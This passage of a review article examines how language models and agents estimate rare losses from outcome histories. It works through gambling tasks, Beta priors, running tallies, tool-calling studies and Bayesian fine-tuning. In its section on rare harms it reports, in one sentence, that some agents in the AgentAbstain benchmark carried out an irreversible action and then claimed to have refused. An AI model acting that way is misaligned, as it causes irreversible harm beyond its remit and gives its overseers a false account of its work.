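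They also fitted a learning rule in which each deck has a value. Every round multiplies this value by a factor A, and a deck's value then changes by the (subjective) worth of the payoff if the player chose it. A works like the discount factor γ in the coin-flip experiments, so past rounds have a total weight of 1/(1 − A):

| Chooser | Good decks, last ten rounds | Fitted A | Total weight, in rounds |
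|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8% | 0.71 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 0.86 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 95.6% | 0.90 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2% | 0.94 | 17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 0.98 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 0.99 | 76 |

All five models learned faster than people, and four of them almost always picked a good deck by the end. The fitted values suggest that the models also have longer memories than people. However, a deck's value in this rule is a running total instead of an average, so a deck that is chosen often gains value even if its average payoff is modest. A high A may therefore partly reflect a habit of repeating earlier choices.

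Li and colleagues also made the task easier by stating in the prompt that some chests were worse than others, that avoiding them was the way to win, and that the chests didn't change during the game. An agent in real use rarely gets such a warning. The models may also have recognised the game, which is famous, even though the researchers reworded it and changed the payoffs to limit recall.

In one of the study's other two games, the rule for matching cards changed without notice. Most models did better than people, but all except DeepSeek R1 made more errors from sticking to the old rule than from other causes, while people made more errors from other causes. In the other game, the odds were stated, so there was no risk to infer. The player guessed which of two colours of box hid a coin and bet between 5% and 95% of its points. Each phase lasted eight rounds and began with 100 points. o4-mini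 and DeepSeek R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds and came close to the benchmark, which always bets 95% on the more likely colour.

This benchmark maximises the average score, but following it is dangerous for an agent that can be ruined. If each of the eight possible ratios of boxes, from 1:9 to 9:1, comes up once in a phase, betting 95% each time gives an average final score of about 2,060 points. But in 64% of phases at least two guesses are wrong, which leaves 14 points or fewer. Most of the average comes from the 9% of phases in which every guess is right.

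### After a loss

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) gave models a slot machine and a balance they could lose completely. When Llama 3.1 8B had to bet the same amount every round, it usually stopped at its first loss and went bankrupt in 2 to 5% of runs. When it could choose its bet each round, up to the same $70 limit, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of runs.

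Part of this difference may be mechanical. A player that starts with $100 and loses a $70 bet can't bet $70 again, but it can keep playing if the rules let it bet less. We can't tell from bankruptcy rates what odds the model had inferred, only that the same model can seem cautious or reckless depending on what the rules allow after a loss.

Agents that store notes between tasks can also keep acting on one unlucky result. In Nakayashiki's experiment, models sometimes dropped the more reliable of two tools after reading their own lesson from a chance failure. Qwen 3.8 Max did this in 39% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Chance successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again in an average of 0.4% of cases with their own lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

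This asymmetry could make selective sampling worse, because an agent that wrongly drops a tool stops collecting the results that would correct the mistake. The experiment tested only the next choice, and the agent could always see the log of past runs. An agent that relies only on its own notes might recover more slowly or not at all.

### Stop or continue after 100 gains?

Suppose an agent has a record of 100 gains and no losses, knows that a loss of 200 units is possible, and has to decide whether to take the action again. As before, the action pays on average only if the chance of a loss is below 1/201. After n gains and no losses, a Beta prior with parameters α for losses and β for gains puts that chance at α/(α + β + n), so continuing pays when

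n > 200α − β.

The uniform prior has α = β = 1, so the action breaks even after 199 gains. With α = β = ½, it takes 99.5. The table sets such thresholds beside the estimates given earlier for a list of 100 gains:

| Basis for the decision | Chance of a loss after 100 gains | Value of one more action | Gains needed before continuing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 0 | +1.00 | 1 |
| Beta(½, ½) prior | 0.495% | +0.005 | 100 |
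| Uniform prior | 0.98% | −0.97 | 200 |
| 95% upper bound | about 3% | about −5 | about 600 |

An agent can't settle the choice between these rows by reading its record better, but it can with enough outside knowledge. Suppose it knows of 10 losses in 1,000 comparable actions and adds its own 100 gains. It then estimates the chance of a loss as 10/1,100, or 0.91%, which gives one more action an expected value of −0.83. It would need more than 1,010 gains of its own for continuing to look worthwhile.

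The prior also determines whether an agent would collect this record itself. Under both priors in the table, the chance of a loss before any results is 50% and the expected value of the action is −99.5. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore never take the action, and would never see the 100 gains. It would need to get them from someone else's log or a simulation, or have a good reason to think the action was safe.

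Looking further ahead can change the answer, because each gain makes the action look safer and the agent can stop at its first loss. With a uniform prior after 100 gains, the expected total over H further opportunities, stopping at the first loss, is approximately

101 × ln(1 + H/101) − 201 × H/(101 + H).

This is about −30 for 100 more opportunities, turns positive at roughly 390, and reaches about +59 for 1,000. Continuing can therefore be a sensible experiment when the agent will face the decision many times and can absorb a loss of 200 units. If the true chance of a loss is 1%, the experiment still loses about 99 units on average over 390 opportunities. If the loss would end the run or cause irreversible harm, −200 understates the damage, and the experiment is no longer justified.

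### Agents facing rare harms

An agent that has caused no harm in n actions has little evidence about harms much rarer than 1 in n. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 30,000 harmless actions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of harm per action is below 1 in 10,000, and this holds only if conditions stay the same. For a serious harm, it would be better to limit what the agent may do and give it pooled incident rates from many similar agents than to rely on what it learns from its own history.

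An agent can also recognise a dangerous action from the task itself, without any record of losses. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with pairs of tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Several common claims about deployed agents still lack direct tests. A long run of harmless results could plausibly make an agent careless, as it would if the agent relied on observed frequencies, but none of these experiments had an agent see 100 or more harmless results and then estimate the chance of a disaster. The contract game stopped at nine decisions with a 50% failure rate, and the bandit games mostly used payoffs that came up about half the time. The experiments also don't show whether a current reasoning model that has experienced one rare loss would give it the right weight 50 or 500 actions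 later.

It is also unknown whether agents learn differently from their own results than from another agent's. To test this, one agent could act for several hundred steps while a second read the same results as a finished log. Both would be asked to estimate the chance of a loss and say whether to continue. They would have the same evidence, so any difference in their estimates would come from the first agent having made the choices itself.

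## What makes a model's estimates more accurate?

Letting a model run code removes almost all of its error in reading a list. Training it on an ideal reasoner's answers removes some of that error in tasks that have no simple formula. Neither method reduces sampling error, so the model can't detect the possibility of a loss that hasn't happened yet unless someone supplies information from outside the list.

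The strongest models no longer need help with short, simple lists. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models 50 or 100 labelled records and asked for the probability of an outcome and, separately, for decisions at nine cost ratios. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on either task when they could reason first. Errors appeared with 200 or 300 records whose outcomes depended on three or five features, mostly because the stated probabilities were inaccurate. Some of that inaccuracy arose because the models assumed a different rule from the one the researchers had used. The true probabilities ranged from 2% to 98%, so the test included nothing as rare as the 1% loss in the running example.

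### A running tally

For longer lists, a program can keep five numbers and update them after each outcome x. It adds 1 to the number of outcomes n, x to the sum S, and x² to the sum of squares Q. If x is a loss, it also adds 1 to the number of losses k and checks whether this loss is the largest so far. After 400 outcomes of the running example with three losses, the tally is:

| Quantity | Value |
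|---|---|
| Outcomes, n | 400 |
| Sum, S | −203 |
| Sum of squares, Q | 120,397 |
| Losses, k | 3 |
| Largest loss | 200 |

The mean is S/n = −0.51. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average,

Q/n − (S/n)² = 300.99 − 0.26 ≈ 300.7,

which gives a standard deviation of 17.3. The loss rate is k/n = 0.75%, or (k + 1)/(n + 2) ≈ 1.0% with a uniform prior. The true mean is −1.01 and the true variance about 400, so these estimates are still well off, but all of the gap is sampling error.

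With no reading error, the trade-off between short and long lists disappears, and more outcomes improve the estimate as long as the risk stays constant. Tallies from separate agents are also easy to combine by adding the counts and sums and taking the largest loss across all of them.

A tally leaves out the order of the outcomes, which avoids recency weighting but also hides any sign that the risk has changed. The tally would be the same if the three losses came at positions 391, 395 and 399 as if they came at positions 50, 190 and 330. Under a constant risk, the chance that all three fall in the last ten places is about 1 in 88,000, so anyone who saw the list would suspect that the risk had risen.

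A second tally that gives older outcomes less weight can detect a late cluster of losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated loss rate is 2.9% for the late cluster and 0.66% for the spread-out losses. Separate tallies for each block of 100 outcomes would also help, though less. They would show 0, 0, 0 and 3 losses, which would happen about 1.5% of the time if the risk were constant.

A tally of five numbers also captures little of the distribution's shape. If losses vary in size, the tally includes the largest loss but not how many exceeded 50 units. It also omits the circumstances of each outcome, such as which server an agent was working on. Keeping the full log and recomputing from it is therefore safer than keeping only the tally.

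### Do agents call a statistics tool when they need one?

A tool only helps if the agent uses it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 18 sets of tasks in which a tool is sometimes needed and sometimes not, and used them to test six open models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Llama 3.3 70B. One set, StatisticsEnv, offers a function that computes a chosen statistic and another that returns a full summary of the data.

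By default, the models called tools too often. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. When estimating a risk, too many calls are better than too few, because skipping a necessary call can lead to a wrong answer, while an unnecessary one wastes a little time and money.

The trouble starts when the prompt discourages calls. The table shows what happened when it described tools as expensive and told the models to use them sparingly. The task descriptions are for StatisticsEnv, but the results pool all the environments, so they are only indirect evidence about statistics:

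| Difficulty | StatisticsEnv task | Correct with no tools | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Mean or median of 3–5 numbers | 69% | −0.55 | −6.3 |
| Medium | Standard deviation or percentile of 8–15 numbers | 54% | −0.47 | −7.9 |
| Hard | Correlation between lists of 20–30 numbers | 16% | −0.35 | −11.1 |

The models cut more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones, but they were not nearly selective enough. Qwen3 14B made about half as many calls overall, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them on easy tasks, but the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool and then almost never produced a valid call.

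The models' internal activity predicted the need for a tool much better than their behaviour did. A simple classifier that read this activity before the model answered had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 for predicting whether the model would fail without a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues then used the classifier to start each answer with a sentence for or against calling a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, although Llama 3.1 8B lost about ten points.

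StatisticsEnv is also an imperfect model of good practice, because the agent has to copy the numbers into the call. If the agent leaves out a loss, the tool returns an exact answer for an incomplete list. A tool that reads the log directly avoids this error.

### When precomputed summaries add something to code

GPT-4.1-mini counted almost perfectly once it could run Python. *SleuthBench*, by Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), shows that a ready-made summary can still help an agent that already has code, depending on the question.

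They took six public datasets, cut each to 1,000 rows and planted a known pattern in each test table. Some questions were about data quality, such as which label stands for missing values. Others were about how features affect an outcome, such as which two columns have the strongest joint effect. Each of 70 combinations of table and pattern came with a technical and a business wording. Six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered all 140 questions twice. They had Python alone the first time, and Python plus a set of precomputed results the second:

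| Questions | Python alone | Python plus precomputed results |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Feature effects, technical wording | 51.0% | 70.8% |
| Feature effects, business wording | 32.8% | 65.1% |

The models could have calculated these results themselves, so the gain probably came from knowing what to examine. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna had to find the pair of columns with the strongest joint effect on road traffic. With Python alone, it chose weather description and month, which have 336 possible combinations, or about three rows for each. With so few rows per combination, chance differences can look like a strong effect. The code's arithmetic was correct, but its measure of effect strength didn't separate sampling error from real patterns. The model found the right pair, month and temperature, after inspecting precomputed interaction graphs.

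The summary the models received included averages, distributions and outlier reports, as well as the effects of each feature and pair of features from an already fitted statistical model. The experiment didn't test the fitted effects separately, so the plain statistics may have contributed little to the gain. The gain was also much smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model with Python alone. Sol went from 71.9% to 78.1% on feature effects, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 29.7% to 65.6%.

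Estimating the rate of a known kind of loss is more like the data-quality questions, because the agent knows what to count. Precomputed results should matter more when the agent has to find out which circumstances make losses likely.

### Training on the answers of an ideal reasoner

Sometimes the outcomes are evidence about something hidden, and nobody has written a program to infer it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies a case simple enough to have an exact answer. An assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a simulated user has a fixed preference at one of five levels, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. There are 624 possible users.

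The ideal reasoner, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each round it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, averages the preferences of those who remain, and recommends the flight that scores best on that average. After one and five rounds, Qiu and colleagues tested each assistant on new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time:

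| Assistant | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models learned little after the first round, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. Gemma did no better after 30 rounds, or when told to think step by step. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest flight.

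Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations, either to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, or to give the correct answer every time. Imitating the Bayesian Assistant worked better. After five rounds, Gemma reached 76% when trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers and 61% when trained on the correct ones. The figures were 75% and 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

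In the first round, no assistant can know what the user wants, so the correct answer depends on information that isn't in the prompt. The Bayesian Assistant's answer depends only on evidence in the prompt, so the model can learn the rule behind it.

The skill transferred to new tasks, with some loss. The table shows accuracy after five rounds for models trained only on flights, and for models trained directly on the shopping task:

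| Model | Hotels, untrained | Hotels, trained on flights | Shopping, untrained | Shopping, trained on flights | Shopping, trained on shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 66% | 54% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 65% | 59% | 70% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 59% | 43% | 69% | 81% |

The shopping task used real products with text descriptions, for which a Bayesian program would be hard to write. This is the best argument for training a model instead of writing code. On this task, however, the advantage over training on correct answers shrank to 3 points for Qwen and 12 for Gemma.

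The trained models even beat the Bayesian Assistant when real people chose the flights. People sometimes choose against their stated preferences. The Bayesian Assistant doesn't account for this, so one such choice makes it permanently rule out the user's true preferences.

A model can also draw the right conclusion and fail to act on it. When Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user into the prompt, untrained Gemma recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. After they trained Gemma on those conclusions instead of the Assistant's recommendations, it chose the right flight 55% of the time, but an outside program using Gemma's stated beliefs did so 79% of the time. Training on both raised Gemma's own accuracy to 78%. Similarly, when Sun, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve decisions,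 and rewarding good decisions didn't improve the stated probabilities.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) analysed Qiu's models. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference, but agreement fell when three of the user's choices were random. They also decoded each model's beliefs from its internal activity and calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. These recommendations agreed with the Assistant more often than the model's own did, by 2 percentage points for the first model and 9 for the second. So the first model's remaining errors came mainly from inaccurate beliefs rather than from failing to use them.

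The trained model still doesn't seem to keep a running tally. When Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted its attention, agreement fell to 56% if it could only pass conclusions from round to round, and to 68% if it could only gather all the evidence at the end. This is weak evidence because both restrictions lowered agreement, but it fits Li and colleagues' proposal that models reconstruct the weight of the evidence each time they answer.

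None of this training involved rare losses, and the usual rewards would do little to improve estimates of them. Sun, Wang and colleagues reward a stated probability with 1 minus its squared error. A model that estimates a 1% chance of loss as zero loses only 0.0001 of the reward, while one that estimates 50% as 45% loses 25 times as much. Their reward for decisions penalizes ignoring the rare loss more heavily. Accepting the losing action lowers the payoff by 1.01 units out of a possible 200, or 0.005 of the reward, which is 50 times the penalty for estimating the probability as zero but still small. Mathematical training, which seemed to improve choices from histories, doesn't obviously help with rare losses either.

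### Losses that have not happened yet

After 100 gains and no losses, exact counting and a summary of the same outcomes both give a loss rate of zero. An action that never loses always produces this result, but an action with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing on each try also produces it 90.5% of the time. Seeing 100 gains therefore raises the odds of the first action over the second by a factor of only 1.1, so it should barely change what someone already believed about such a small risk.

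The list also contains no information about the size of the loss, L. With the uniform prior's estimate of 1/102, the action is worth (101 − L)/102 per try, which is +0.79 if the loss is 20 units, −0.97 if it is 200 and −195 if it is 20,000. A model can't find out which value is right through better arithmetic or a summary of the list, just as GPT-4 couldn't learn the rewards of buttons it had stopped pressing from the summaries in the bandit games.

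Records of similar actions can help, but someone has to judge how similar they are, and that judgement can change the decision. In the earlier example, 10 losses in 1,000 comparable actions kept the estimated chance of a loss at 0.91% after the agent's own 100 gains. If the actions are only loosely comparable, one might count each record as a tenth of an outcome, a method statisticians call a power prior. The estimate is then 1/200, or 0.5%, and the action almost breaks even. If each record counts as a hundredth of an outcome, the estimate is 0.09% and the action looks clearly worth taking.

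A language model could supply outside knowledge itself. *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression* explores this for statistical analysis but warns that the information in models is unstructured and can come out biased or wrong. In *OPENESTIMATE*, combining a model's prior with five samples usually improved the estimate, but the quantities being estimated were ordinary averages, such as salaries and weights. A model's prior for rare disasters deserves much less trust, because such events are by definition unusual, and untrained Gemma did worse in the flight task the further a user's preferences were from its prior.

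Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, proposes a way to rely less on any single guess. A language model reads an informal description of the problem and writes many formal statistical models of it. A program then fits each of them to the data and takes a weighted average of the results. Suppose it writes just two for the running example, one with no losses and one with a 1% chance of losing 200, and considers them equally likely at first. After 100 gains, Bayes' rule leaves the second with a weight of

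0.366/(1 + 0.366) = 27%,

so the averaged chance of a loss is 0.27%. That keeps the danger in view, though it values the action at +0.46 and would still recommend it. If none of the models had included a loss, the estimate would have stayed at zero however carefully the program averaged them.

Outside information is more useful when it includes the number of records behind it. Suppose an agent has seen 100 gains and no losses, and is told that similar actions lose 1% of the time. Adding its own results lowers the estimated loss rate to 0.5% if the 1% comes from one loss in 100 fully comparable actions, but only to 0.99% if it comes from 100 losses in 10,000. Models often give counts the wrong weight when they answer without reasoning, so it would be sensible to leave this calculation to code as well.
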